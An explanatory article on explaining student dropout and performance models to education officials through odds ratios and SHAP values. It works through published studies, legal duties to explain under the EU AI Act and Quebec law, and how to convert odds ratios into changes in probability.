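# Explaining student-outcome models to education policy-makers with odds ratios and SHAP values

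## Odds, logistic regression and tree ensembles

A student-outcome model uses records a school or university already keeps to estimate how likely a student is to drop out, fail a course or score below a set level on a test. Education ministries, school districts and universities use these models to find students who may need help, and their staff often ask which records most affect the estimates. Analysts usually answer with odds ratios for logistic regression, long a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and with SHAP values (from "SHapley Additive exPlanations") for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees.

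*Statistical and machine learning models for predicting university dropout and scholarship impact* (Romero, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fitted both kinds of model to the records of 4,424 students at the Polytechnic Institute of Portalegre in Portugal. The records held 36 variables, including grades, age at enrollment, unpaid tuition and scholarships. The event a model estimates, here dropping out, is its outcome. The variables it uses to make the estimate are its predictors, which machine-learning papers call features.

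### Probability, odds and log-odds

If 20 of every 100 students at a school drop out, the probability of dropping out is 0.20. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so here they are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, or one dropout for every four students who stay. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
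|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |

Probability, odds and log-odds rise and fall together, and converting one into another loses no information. But a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while log-odds can take any value, with zero at an even chance. UCLA's teaching page *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression* gives this as a main reason for using log-odds, because a sum of terms can also take any value and so suits log-odds better than probability.

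### Logistic regression

Logistic regression sets the log-odds of the outcome equal to such a sum:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, the *x*'s are the predictors, and the β's are coefficients. The software picks the coefficients that make the outcomes in past data most probable.

To see what a coefficient means, take two students who differ by one unit in *x*₁ and in nothing else. Every other term is the same for both, so their log-odds differ by exactly β₁. A difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and raising *e* to that power (exponentiating) undoes the logarithm:

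$$\frac{\text{odds at } x_1+1}{\text{odds at } x_1} = e^{\beta_1}$$

This factor is the odds ratio for that predictor.

In an example from UCLA, 49 of 200 students are in an honors class. Among the male students, 17 were in the class and 74 were not, which gives odds of 0.23. Among the female students, the counts were 32 and 77, which gives odds of 0.42. Dividing the female odds by the male odds gives an odds ratio of 1.81. A logistic regression with sex as its only predictor has a coefficient of 0.593 for sex, and *e* to the power 0.593 is also 1.81. With so few students the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval, from 0.93 to 3.53, includes 1, the value for no difference.

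For a numeric predictor, the odds ratio applies to each one-unit increase. In a model that contains only the math score, every extra point multiplies the odds of being in the honors class by 1.17, whatever score the student starts from. These factors compound, so ten extra points (one standard deviation on that test) multiply the odds by about 4.8.

When UCLA added math and reading scores to a model that included only sex, the odds ratio for female students rose from 1.81 to 2.66 on the same 200 students. The first figure compares all the female students with all the male students, while the second compares female and male students with equal math and reading scores. An odds ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else was in the model.

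An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds, and subtracting it from 1 gives the size of the reduction. Romero and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.396 for scholarship holders, using a close relative of logistic regression that lets numeric predictors have curved effects. By this estimate, their odds of dropping out were about 60% lower than those of comparable students without a scholarship. The paper's text gives the reduction as nearly 40%, apparently because the ratio itself was mistaken for the reduction.

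A logistic regression returns a probability. To turn it into a classifier, a model that sorts each case into a class such as "will drop out" or "will not", someone has to choose a threshold. Molnar's chapter *Logistic Regression* gives 0.5 as an example. A university with many tutors might prefer 0.3 and flag more students. Changing the threshold doesn't change the coefficients, so the odds ratios stay the same too.

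### Correlation, interaction and confounding

The definition of an odds ratio depends heavily on the condition "and in nothing else", which can be hard to meet with school data.

Two predictors are correlated when the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. At Portalegre, the number of courses that students passed in their first semester and the number they passed in their second had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Few students did well in one semester and badly in the next, so the records hold little evidence about the effect of changing one number while the other stays the same. Romero and colleagues removed the first-semester variables before fitting their models. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, also recommend removing one of any highly correlated pair. This is sensible for prediction, but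 the remaining predictor then represents both.

Two predictors interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. UCLA tested for an interaction by adding a term that multiplies sex by math score. In the resulting model, each extra math point multiplies the odds of being in the honors class by 1.14 for male students and by 1.22 for female students, so math no longer has a single odds ratio. The gap between 1.14 and 1.22 could easily be due to chance in a sample this small (p = 0.21). In logistic regression the analyst has to add such terms by hand, so the model leaves out any interaction that nobody thought to include.

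Confounding means a predictor and the outcome share a cause, so the association between them differs from the effect of one on the other. For example, students with good grades are more likely both to win a scholarship and to stay enrolled, so scholarship holders would drop out less often even if the money did nothing. Romero and colleagues tried to remove this confounding by matching students on grades, tuition debts, parents' occupations and many other factors. They caution that causes missing from the records, such as family expectations or mental health, could still bias the result.

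The effect of confounding on an odds ratio is easiest to see in made-up data, where the causes are known. Sidebotham and Jones simulated 400 heart-surgery patients and made kidney disease more common among the older ones, who were also more likely to die. With kidney disease as the only predictor, its odds ratio for death was 2.03. Adding age, sex and type of surgery to the model lowered it to 1.42, which was no longer clearly distinguishable from 1.

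### Decision trees

A decision tree makes its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. To build one, the software starts with all the students in the training data, tries every possible cut point on every predictor (absent more than 5 days, more than 6 days, and so on), and keeps the split that most improves the predictions. It repeats this search within each resulting group until further splits improve the predictions too little or the tree reaches a size limit. The final groups are called leaves. In a simple tree, a student's predicted risk is the share of training students in the same leaf who dropped out.

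An invented school will serve as the running example. It has 400 students, whom the model classes by frequent absence (yes or no) and family poverty (yes or no), with 100 students in each of the four combinations. The predicted risk of dropout is 50% for students who are both often absent and poor, and 10% for everyone else, so the average prediction is 20%. Two splits are enough to draw the model:

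```
Frequently absent?
├── no ───> risk 10%   (200 students)
└── yes ──> Family in poverty?
            ├── no ───> risk 10%   (100 students)
            └── yes ──> risk 50%   (100 students)
```

Absence and poverty interact here about as strongly as two predictors can. Half of the poor students and half of the others are often absent, so the two predictors are uncorrelated. Any difficulty in summarizing this model therefore comes from the interaction alone.

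The order of the splits is arbitrary in this case. Splitting on either absence or poverty first gives groups with average risks of 30% and 10%, so the software has to break a tie. A tree with poverty at the top would make the same predictions for all 400 students.

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, from the guide to a widely used Python library, lists ease of reading among the advantages of the method, and for a tree of this size that is plainly right. The trouble is accuracy. A single large tree tends to fit accidents of the data it grew on, and the two common kinds of tree ensemble deal with this in different ways.

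### Random forests and boosting

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew many trees, each on its own random sample of the training cases. The samples were drawn with replacement, so each one repeated some cases and left out about a third. At each split, the software could choose only from a small random subset of the predictors. The finished trees then voted on the class. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes a variant that averages the trees' probabilities instead, and explains that either approach helps because the trees make partly different errors, some of which cancel.

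In Breiman's main comparison, the forest had a lower error rate than its individual trees on all 19 datasets. On one set of 768 diabetes cases, the forest's error rate was 24.2% and the individual trees' was 33.1%. The improvement over a single well-made tree would be somewhat smaller, because each tree in a forest is trained on a resampled dataset with a restricted choice of predictors.

Friedman (2001) developed gradient boosting for regression trees, among other models, in *Greedy function approximation*. The method starts from a constant prediction and adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. The final score is the sum of the constant and all the trees' contributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, this score is in log-odds, which the software then converts to a probability.

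XGBoost is a popular program for this. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, derive the number that each leaf adds. For a yes-or-no outcome it works out as

$$w = \frac{\sum (y - p)}{\sum p(1-p) + \lambda}$$

where the sums run over the students in the leaf, *y* is 1 for a student who dropped out and 0 for one who did not, *p* is the current prediction, and λ is a penalty that keeps the numbers small.

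Suppose the invented school's dropout rates in the training data match the tree above and λ is zero. Boosting starts by giving every student the average risk of 20%, or log-odds of −1.39. Among the 100 students who are both absent and poor, the model predicts 20 dropouts and the data contain 50, so the leaf's number is 30/16 = 1.875. Among the other 300 students, the model predicts 60 dropouts and the data contain 30, so their leaf's number is −30/48 = −0.625.

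Analysts usually add only a fraction of each tree's output, so that later trees can contribute too. With a fraction of one tenth, the predicted risk after one tree is 23.2% for the first group and 19.0% for the rest. Each later tree narrows the remaining gap, and after fifty trees the predictions are within half a percentage point of 50% and 10%.

Of the 29 winning entries that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost. Chen and Guestrin list dropout from online courses among the problems that winning teams had used it for. Researchers still often compare new models with boosted trees. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses the boosting program CatBoost as a strong baseline alongside newer neural networks for tables such as TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2.

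The gain over simpler models can be small, though. At Portalegre, XGBoost classified 88.2% of the test students correctly and penalized logistic regression 87.5%, a difference of about five students in a test set of roughly 680.

### Why coefficients cannot summarize a tree ensemble

Tree ensembles are hard to interpret partly because they can be too large to read by eye. The largest XGBoost model that Romero and colleagues tried had 200 trees, each up to six splits deep. A tree of that depth can have 64 leaves, so the model could hold 12,800 leaf values, and the same predictor might appear in hundreds of splits at different cut points.

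Tree ensembles are hard to summarize less because of their size than because the effect of one predictor can depend on another, which happens even in the two-split tree. In a logistic regression, one coefficient can summarize a predictor because it applies equally to every student. In the invented school, frequent absence adds 40 percentage points to a poor student's predicted risk and nothing to anyone else's, so no single number for absence is right for both groups. A logistic regression could reproduce these predictions only if the analyst added an interaction term for absence and poverty. Trees can capture such interactions without the analyst specifying them. According to the scikit-learn documentation, a tree of depth *h* can capture interactions of order *h*, and an ensemble may contain a great many of them.

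An odds ratio is a single factor for the whole model: the odds of the outcome are multiplied by it when a predictor rises by one unit and the model's other predictors stay the same. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) describes a SHAP value as the part of the gap between a single prediction and the average prediction that is due to one predictor.

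## What education policy-makers want explained, and why

Odds ratios and SHAP values both describe a model. The officials who ask for them usually have to make decisions about students, schools or budgets, and a description of the model helps more with some of those decisions than with others.

*Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits to identify who needs explanations of a predictive model. It lists the analysts who build the model, the senior officials who adopt or audit it, the staff who act on its predictions, and the people those actions affect. In a school district, these could be the data team, the superintendent, the counselors, and the students and their parents. Each group might mean something different when it asks which factors matter.

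### Five questions behind "which factors matter?"

| Question | Can an odds ratio answer it? | Can a SHAP value answer it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model flag this student? | Partly, once an analyst combines it with the student's own records | Yes, for the risk estimate | The rule that turned risk estimates into a list |
| What does the model rely on overall? | Yes for a logistic regression without interactions, but not as a ranking | Yes, as a ranking | The range of each predictor and the direction of its effect |
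| Is the model fair and sound enough to use? | No, though an odd value can be a warning | No, though an odd value can be a warning | Error rates on new students, group by group |
| Where should money go? | No | No | The cost and effect of each program, and a stated aim |
| What would reduce dropout? | Only if the study design deals with confounding | No | A trial or a careful comparison |

A counselor who asks about one student wants to know why the model estimated that student's risk as it did. In the invented school, a student who is poor and often absent has a predicted risk of 50%, which is 30 points above the average. SHAP values attribute 15 of those points to absence and 15 to poverty. With a logistic regression, an analyst can similarly calculate each predictor's contribution in log-odds by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the student's value and the average.

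Neither calculation explains the list of flagged students, because the list also depends on how many students the school can help. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a mental health team that could reach only 200 people at a time and housing inspectors who could visit about 300 buildings a month. Suppose the invented school has counselors for 60 students, and the model gives 100 students the same 50% risk. Then 40 of them get no counseling, even though their SHAP values are identical to those of the 60 who do. A parent who asks why their child is not on the list needs to be told how the school chose among students with the same risk.

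An official deciding whether to adopt a model may care more about what it relies on across all students. Odds ratios are a poor way to rank predictors because their size depends on the unit of measurement. In UCLA's honors-class example, sex looks like a stronger predictor than math score if the analyst counts the score in single points, but a weaker one if the score is counted in tens. The mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a predictor's SHAP values over all cases, doesn't change when an analyst rescales a predictor. However, it doesn't show the direction of the effect, and a predictor that matters a lot for a few students can rank below one that matters slightly for everybody.

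An explanation can raise doubts about a model, for instance if it ranks student ID number among the most important features. But to find out whether the model is sound, someone has to compare its predictions with the outcomes of students who were not in its training data, separately for each group the district cares about. A model that doesn't use family income can still miss a larger share of future dropouts among poor students than among rich ones.

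A risk model doesn't contain all the information needed to answer the question about money. Suppose a tutoring program lowers the risk of dropping out from 50% to 46% for students who are both poor and often absent, and from 10% to 5% for everyone else. Giving 60 places to the high-risk group would prevent 2.4 dropouts on average, while giving them to other students would prevent 3. A ministry might still prefer the high-risk group because those students are worse off. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* points out that governments often leave the aims of a policy unstated, because the policy began as a compromise between people with different goals. An analyst cannot choose between the two groups of students without knowing the aim.

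Officials probably most want an answer to the last question, what would reduce dropout. In the invented school, poor students who attend regularly have a predicted risk of only 10%, but they are different students from the poor, absent ones, so this doesn't show that better attendance would lower an absent student's risk from 50% to 10%. If a job or an illness both keeps the absent students away from class and makes them leave, a campaign against absence might improve attendance without reducing dropout. Romero and colleagues needed their matched comparison, not just a fitted model, to say anything about the effect of scholarships.

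### Why officials ask for explanations

Policy-makers want models explained partly because they are accountable for the decisions they make with them. A superintendent has to defend decisions to parents, a school board and perhaps a legislature, and "the model ranked your child highly" is a weak defense. *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (2023) argues that if nobody can see how a model reaches its estimates, it is hard to tell whether the model is fair, whether officials are reading the evidence correctly, and who should answer for a mistake. The paper is about governments' use of models that estimate how a policy's effect differs from person to person, but the argument also applies to prediction.

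The paper recommends explanation tools and simpler models. Where these are not enough, it leaves users to decide whether more powerful estimation is worth the loss of transparency. At Portalegre, XGBoost was barely more accurate than logistic regression, so it does not seem worth the loss there.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also identify five uses for explanations in public policy:

- finding faults in a model
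- building enough trust for people to adopt it
- helping staff judge when to overrule a prediction
- helping them choose an intervention
- giving affected people some recourse, meaning a way to contest a result or change what led to it

An explanation for a single student seems most useful to a school for choosing an intervention. A student whom the model flags mainly for unpaid tuition probably needs a different conversation from one it flags for failed courses. The explanation helps if the predictor reflects the student's actual difficulty, which a counselor can check by asking the student.

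The group found little evidence that explanations serve any of these uses. In slides hosted by the Mexican technology site SG (2022), Amarasinghe grades the methods for each use. For trust, better decisions and choice of intervention, the slides list methods that might apply but no evaluation showing a benefit. There was some evidence for fault-finding and recourse, but none of it had been validated in real use. One reason, according to the 2023 article, is that researchers had mostly tested their methods on benchmark data, with online crowd workers standing in for officials.

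An explanation does harm if it persuades counselors to trust and rely on a bad model, and a plausible list of factors can do that however poor the model is. Peet, Vegetabile and colleagues warn in *Machine learning in public policy* that overconfidence and misread algorithms can perpetuate structural inequities.

Auditors also need to hold machine learning systems to account. According to Brookings, this will almost always mean monitoring a system's results after the fact, yet governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of policy outcomes. This may be part of the appeal of explanations, since a district can produce a SHAP chart on the day it trains a model but must wait a year or more for error rates on new students.

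### What recent studies offer policy-makers

Researchers often present SHAP analyses of education data as a guide to policy. Several 2025 studies use data from the 2022 round of PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, in which the OECD tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. PISA sorts scores into levels, and level 2 marks basic proficiency.

*Identifying the Post-Pandemic Determinants of Low Performing Students in Latin America* (Delprato, 2025) compares students in ten countries. One analysis covers students below level 1 and at level 1 (16,236 cases), and the other covers students at levels 1 and 2 (9,484 cases). Delprato used a stacked model, which combines the predictions of several classifiers, and ranked the predictors by their SHAP values. The student most likely to be in the lowest group spoke a minority language, had repeated a grade, came from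 a poor family with no digital devices at home, and worked for pay half the week. Repetition in primary school, household wealth and educational technology were among the ten leading predictors in at least eight of the ten countries.

Delprato offers these results to help identify and target the students whom the region's schools have left furthest behind. The profile seems useful for identifying them, but it is a much weaker guide to what schools should change, although the paper calls the predictors "determinants" and "drivers". Schools make students repeat a grade because they are doing badly, so repetition is at least partly a result of low performance. PISA also tests each student only once, so the data can't show whether a student's results change when their circumstances do.

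*Academic Resilience in the Latin America Region Post COVID-19 Pandemic* (Delprato and Sandoval-Hernández, 2025) examines why some poor students do well. Among the poorest 40% of students in nine countries, 21.2% reached level 2 in all three subjects. The best model, gradient boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.911. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

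The study defined academic resilience in four ways, and the leading factors changed with the definition. Under one definition, they mostly concerned the student and home, such as books, digital devices, gender, homework, grade repetition and paid work. Under another, they concerned the school, including its size, its internet-connected computers and the share of certified teachers. A minister might therefore fund books for families or teacher certification, depending on which ranking they saw. The difference may come partly from how the study constructed the outcome. One of its two main definitions starts from a statistical model's estimate of a student's chance of reaching level 2. That model includes a separate term for each school, which would favor school characteristics in any later ranking.

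*Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Efficiency Gaps between Private and Public Schools* (Delprato, 2025) is the study closest to a budget question. It scores 2,034 schools in nine countries on efficiency, meaning how close each school's results come to the best that schools achieve with similar resources. Private schools scored nearly 0.10 higher than public schools on academic efficiency. SHAP values linked low efficiency in public schools to poor school climate, grade repetition, truancy and students' paid work.

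The study compared private schools with the best private schools and public schools with the best public ones. The gap therefore shows that private schools are closer to the best of their group than public schools are to theirs. It doesn't show that private schools would produce more learning with the same budget. A SHAP ranking of the factors associated with inefficiency also doesn't include the cost of changing them.

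Gomez-Talal, Bote-Curiel and Rojo-Alvarez (2025), in *Understanding the Disparities in Mathematics Performance*, also wanted a method that educators as well as researchers could understand, and applied SHAP to the PISA mathematics results of 26,657 students in Spain. They sensibly added a column of random noise to the predictors to check the SHAP analysis. But they also dropped 9,286 students with missing answers, about a quarter of the original sample. Students who skip questions may well differ from the rest, and if they do, the ranking describes only the students who were kept.

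### The Moroccan dropout pipeline

*A Modular and Explainable Machine Learning Pipeline for Student Dropout Prediction* (2025), by researchers in Rabat and Ifrane, makes the most ambitious offer, with explanations the researchers describe as "governance-ready". They used 17,883 undergraduate records from one Moroccan institution, with 91 predictors. Of these students, 2,856 (16%) had dropped out. The researchers trained nine models on four fifths of the records and tested them on the rest.

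XGBoost performed best, with an AUC of 0.993. It identified 94.4% of the dropouts in the test set, compared with 90.4% for logistic regression. The difference in false alarms was larger, as the published rates imply about 75 for XGBoost and about 240 for logistic regression among the 3,577 test students.

The explanation layer ranks predictors by SHAP value and separates those that raise risk from those that lower it. It also flags students for human review, including those with estimates close to 50% and those whose SHAP values are unusually large for their estimated risk. The pipeline also reports errors by credit load, academic division and major.

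The end date of a pre-registration hold, an administrative block that can keep a student from enrolling, ranks highest. Its mean absolute SHAP value in the XGBoost model is 1.90 in log-odds, compared with 0.72 for the next predictor, the number of courses passed. For one student with an estimated dropout risk below 0.1%, the date lowered the log-odds of dropout by 3.70, dividing the odds by about 40.

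This could be leakage, where a predictor contains information that exists only because the outcome has already happened. If a hold ends when a student returns to register, its end date partly records who came back. The date might also separate older cohorts from recent ones, who have had less time to drop out. In either case, the model would do worse on current students than in the test.

When the researchers repeated the exercise on the public Portalegre records, which have no hold dates, the AUC for XGBoost fell to 0.922. The drop fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the two institutions differ in many other ways. The researchers warn that hold dates may encode administrative processes and call for tests that remove such predictors, but they report no such test.

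The SHAP ranking was useful here because it revealed a doubtful predictor. The problem is the paper's interpretation, which counts administrative deadlines among the "educationally significant" factors behind its predictions. A dean who accepted this might move deadlines to try to improve student outcomes.

The fairness tables also leave out gender and socioeconomic status, which were neither available nor approved for the analysis, so they cannot show whether the model misses dropouts more often among women or poor students. XGBoost missed 4.4% of dropouts in the larger academic division and 14.5% in the smaller one. The paper describes the second figure as acceptable and notes that estimates for small groups are unstable. It also states that where decisions are legally binding, explanations such as SHAP do not replace models that people can read directly.

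### Legal duties to explain

In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and those in education are deciding admissions or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

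The list doesn't mention dropout prediction. It seems to cover a model that uses predicted scores to steer students into a lower track, but whether it covers one that only triggers an offer of tutoring is less clear. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile individuals, and a risk score for each student is a form of profiling.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on output from an Annex III high-risk system, with one exception that does not concern schools (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's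 role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

The duty falls on the school or ministry that uses the system, even if a vendor built it. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, the duty also applies when a human makes the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which covers only fully automated decisions. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method. A list of SHAP values could help explain a student's score but would probably not be enough on its own, because it leaves out how the school used the score.

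The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the first harmonized standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest were still in development.

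The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether students can use it yet, because the right exists only for high-risk systems and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed to December 2027.

The Act will apply to systems already in service by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A ministry that introduced a dropout model in 2026 and did not change its design significantly could therefore wait until that date to comply.

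Quebec already has a narrower duty, in force since September 2023. Section 65.2 of its law on access to documents held by public bodies covers decisions that such a body bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information. Public bodies include school service centers and universities. The body must tell the person affected that it decided this way and, on request, give the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind the decision. The person must also have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

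"Main factors" is close to what SHAP values provide for a single student, and a threshold would presumably count as a parameter. But the duty to explain does not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision, so a Quebec school whose counselors review each flagged student before acting would not have to provide an explanation under this section.

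## Reporting an odds ratio as a change in probability

An odds ratio explains little to an official until somebody converts it into probabilities. An odds ratio of 0.5 could mean 17 fewer dropouts per hundred students or less than one, depending on how many would otherwise have dropped out. An analyst can do the conversion in six steps:

1. State which outcome the model codes as 1, the reference category of each categorical predictor, and the unit of each numeric one.
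2. Fit the model.
3. Exponentiate the coefficient and both ends of its confidence interval.
4. Choose one or more baseline risks, meaning the probability of the outcome before the predictor changes.
5. Convert the odds ratio into a new probability at each baseline.
6. Report the average marginal effect, which is the change in predicted probability averaged over students, beside the odds ratio.

### Codes, categories and units

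The outcome coded 1 is the event whose odds the model describes. Swapping the codes replaces every odds ratio with its reciprocal, so 0.396 for dropping out becomes 2.53 for graduating. The event also needs a definition. Romero and colleagues counted students who changed course or institution as dropouts and excluded students who were still enrolled from their models. A ministry interested only in students who leave higher education altogether cannot use their figures directly.

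The reference category is the one with which the model compares the others. In the Portalegre results, health students have an odds ratio of 0.481, which readers can interpret only if they know that the comparison is with business students.

A predictor's units matter for the same reason. Romero and colleagues rescaled each numeric predictor to run from 0 to 1, so in a logistic regression on those data, a one-unit rise in age would be the gap between the youngest student and the oldest. A difference that occurs in practice, such as one year of age or five days of absence, is easier to interpret.

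### The coefficient and its confidence limits

Software usually reports a coefficient *b* and its standard error *s*, both in log-odds. The 95% limits of the odds ratio are

$$e^{\,b - 1.96s} \quad \text{and} \quad e^{\,b + 1.96s}$$

*The link between attendance and attainment in an assessment year* (2025), by England's Department for Education, estimates how attendance relates to exam results at age 16. Pupils who attended 50–55% of the time had 1.59 times the odds of success of pupils who attended less than half the time. The standard error of 0.10 applies to the logarithm of this odds ratio, 0.464, so the 95% confidence limits are *e* to the powers 0.464 ± 0.196, or 1.31 and 1.93. Applying ±0.196 to 1.59 itself would give 1.39 to 1.79, which is too narrow.

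Romero and colleagues published p-values for their odds ratios, but no standard errors or confidence limits. The p-value for scholarships is below 0.001, which implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 0.23 to 0.69. At a baseline risk of 50%, those limits correspond to new risks of 19% and 41%, so an interval that wide would matter to a university deciding how much to spend.

### Converting at a baseline risk

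The conversion turns the baseline risk into odds, multiplies by the odds ratio, and turns the result back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. With *p*₀ for the baseline risk and *p*₁ for the new one, this becomes

$$p_1 = \frac{OR \times p_0}{1 - p_0 + OR \times p_0}$$

Suppose a student without a scholarship has a 40% risk of dropping out, or odds of 0.667. Multiplying by 0.396, the odds ratio for scholarship holders at Portalegre, gives 0.264. Dividing that by 1.264 gives a risk of 21%.

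| Risk without a scholarship | Risk with one | Change in percentage points | Relative reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28% | −22 | 43% |
| 40% | 21% | −19 | 48% |
| 20% | 9% | −11 | 55% |
| 5% | 2% | −3 | 59% |

The odds are 60% lower in every row, but the change in risk ranges from 3 points to 22. (Whether the scholarship causes the change is a separate question.) The largest change that an odds ratio can produce at any baseline is

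$$\frac{|1 - \sqrt{OR}|}{1 + \sqrt{OR}}$$

which for 0.396 is 22.8 points, from a risk of 61% to one of 39%.

The change in probability implied by an odds ratio above 1 also depends on the baseline. *Odds Ratios* (Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski, 2018) shows that an odds ratio of 2 can mean a rise from 0.5% to 1%, from 33% to 50%, or from 67% to 80%. The probability doubles in the first case but grows by only about a fifth in the last.

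Dividing the formula by *p*₀ gives the risk ratio, which is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$RR = \frac{OR}{1 - p_0 + OR \times p_0}$$

Osborne (2006), in *Bringing balance and technical accuracy to reporting odds ratios*, recommends that education researchers report risk ratios. In Osborne's example, teachers recommend 35 of 100 boys and 10 of 100 girls for remedial reading. Boys are 3.5 times as likely as girls to be recommended, but their odds are about 4.8 times as high (Osborne gives 4.91 because of rounding). A risk ratio is easier to understand than an odds ratio, but it still leaves out the baseline. A ratio of 3.5 could describe 35% against 10% or 3.5% against 1%, so it is safer to give both risks.

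The baseline should come from the students the decision concerns. In the data Romero and colleagues used, graduates outnumbered dropouts by about 1.5 to 1, so the average dropout risk was near 40%. But they had removed students who were still enrolled, so a university planning for new entrants would do better to use the dropout rate of its own recent cohorts. If that rate is uncertain, the analyst can convert the odds ratio at several plausible baselines, as Grant recommends in *Converting an odds ratio to a range of plausible relative risks*.

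### Average marginal effects

A conversion at one baseline describes one kind of student. To get a figure for a whole student body, the analyst predicts each student's risk twice, once with the predictor set to 1 and once with it set to 0, leaving everything else in the student's record alone. The average of the differences is the average marginal effect:

$$AME = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{p}_i(x=1) - \hat{p}_i(x=0)\right]$$

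For a numeric predictor, the analyst can raise every student's value by a stated amount, such as five days of absence, and average the changes in predicted probability in the same way.

The average marginal effect can be far from the change for a student of average risk. Suppose that, of 100 students without scholarships, 30 have a 90% risk of dropping out, 20 have a 50% risk and 50 have a 6% risk. Their average risk is 40%. With an odds ratio of 0.396, a scholarship is associated with a risk 12 percentage points lower in the first group, 22 points lower in the second and 3.5 points lower in the third. The average marginal effect is a reduction of about 10 points, while converting the odds ratio at the average risk of 40% gives a reduction of 19 points.

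The shortcut overstates the change because odds ratios do not average across groups as probabilities do, a property called noncollapsibility. An analyst with the data should therefore calculate the average marginal effect from the fitted model and give it a confidence interval, for instance by refitting the model on many resamples of the data. A reader with only a published odds ratio can still use the formula, but should apply it to a particular kind of student.

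The same calculation works for a random forest or XGBoost, since it needs only predicted probabilities. *A note on two novel easy-to-interpret feature effect measures* uses such averaged predictions to define a risk ratio and an odds ratio for any classifier. In the invented school, the average predicted risk is 30% with every student set to "frequently absent" and 10% with every student set to "not frequently absent". The average marginal effect is 20 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is 3.86. However, absence raises the predicted risk only for the school's poor students, so an average marginal effect may need a breakdown by group.

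### Correcting the Portalegre results

Romero and colleagues were more helpful than most authors because they printed a reference group and a marginal effect beside every odds ratio. Their mistakes are in the sentences that interpret the table.

| Predictor and odds ratio | Their wording | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarship holder, 0.396 | Odds about 40% lower | Odds 60% lower |
| Scholarship holder, 0.396 | Equivalently, probability 22% lower | 22 percentage points lower at a baseline near 53%, and 11 points lower at 20% |
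| Displaced, meaning the student moved home to study, 1.740 | About two times more likely to drop out | Odds 1.74 times as high; from a baseline of 40%, the risk is 54%, or 1.3 times as high |
| In debt, 5.918 | Probability up by 35.3% | Up by 35.3 percentage points, from about 50% to 86% |

Osborne suggests inverting any ratio below 1 and reversing the comparison, which would probably have prevented the first mistake. The odds of dropping out are 2.5 times as high for students without a scholarship as for students with one, and readers are unlikely to read that as 40%. Osborne also prefers "times as likely" to "times more likely", since the second can be taken to mean an increase over the original amount. Both phrases should be applied only to risk ratios, not odds ratios.

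The word "equivalent" is the most misleading part, because it suggests that the odds ratio always means a change of 22 points. That figure is close to the 22.8-point maximum for this odds ratio, so it could be an average over students only if nearly all of them had risks between about 50% and 70%. Such a narrow range is implausible for a model that separates dropouts from graduates as well as this one does. The figure more likely describes a single hypothetical student. Romero and colleagues drew their curves for numeric predictors that way, holding the other predictors at their mean or median.

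Confusing percentage points with per cent causes errors in the other direction. The paper's conclusion gives a 12.8% increase in the likelihood of dropping out for displaced students. A reader who applies that as a relative increase to a risk of 40% gets 45%, while an increase of 12.8 percentage points would make it 53%.

The ceiling can also help check a published table. An odds ratio of 0.481, the figure for health students, can lower a risk by at most 18.1 percentage points. The reduction in the table is 18.8 points, so at least one of the two published numbers looks wrong.

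### Attendance and exam grades in England

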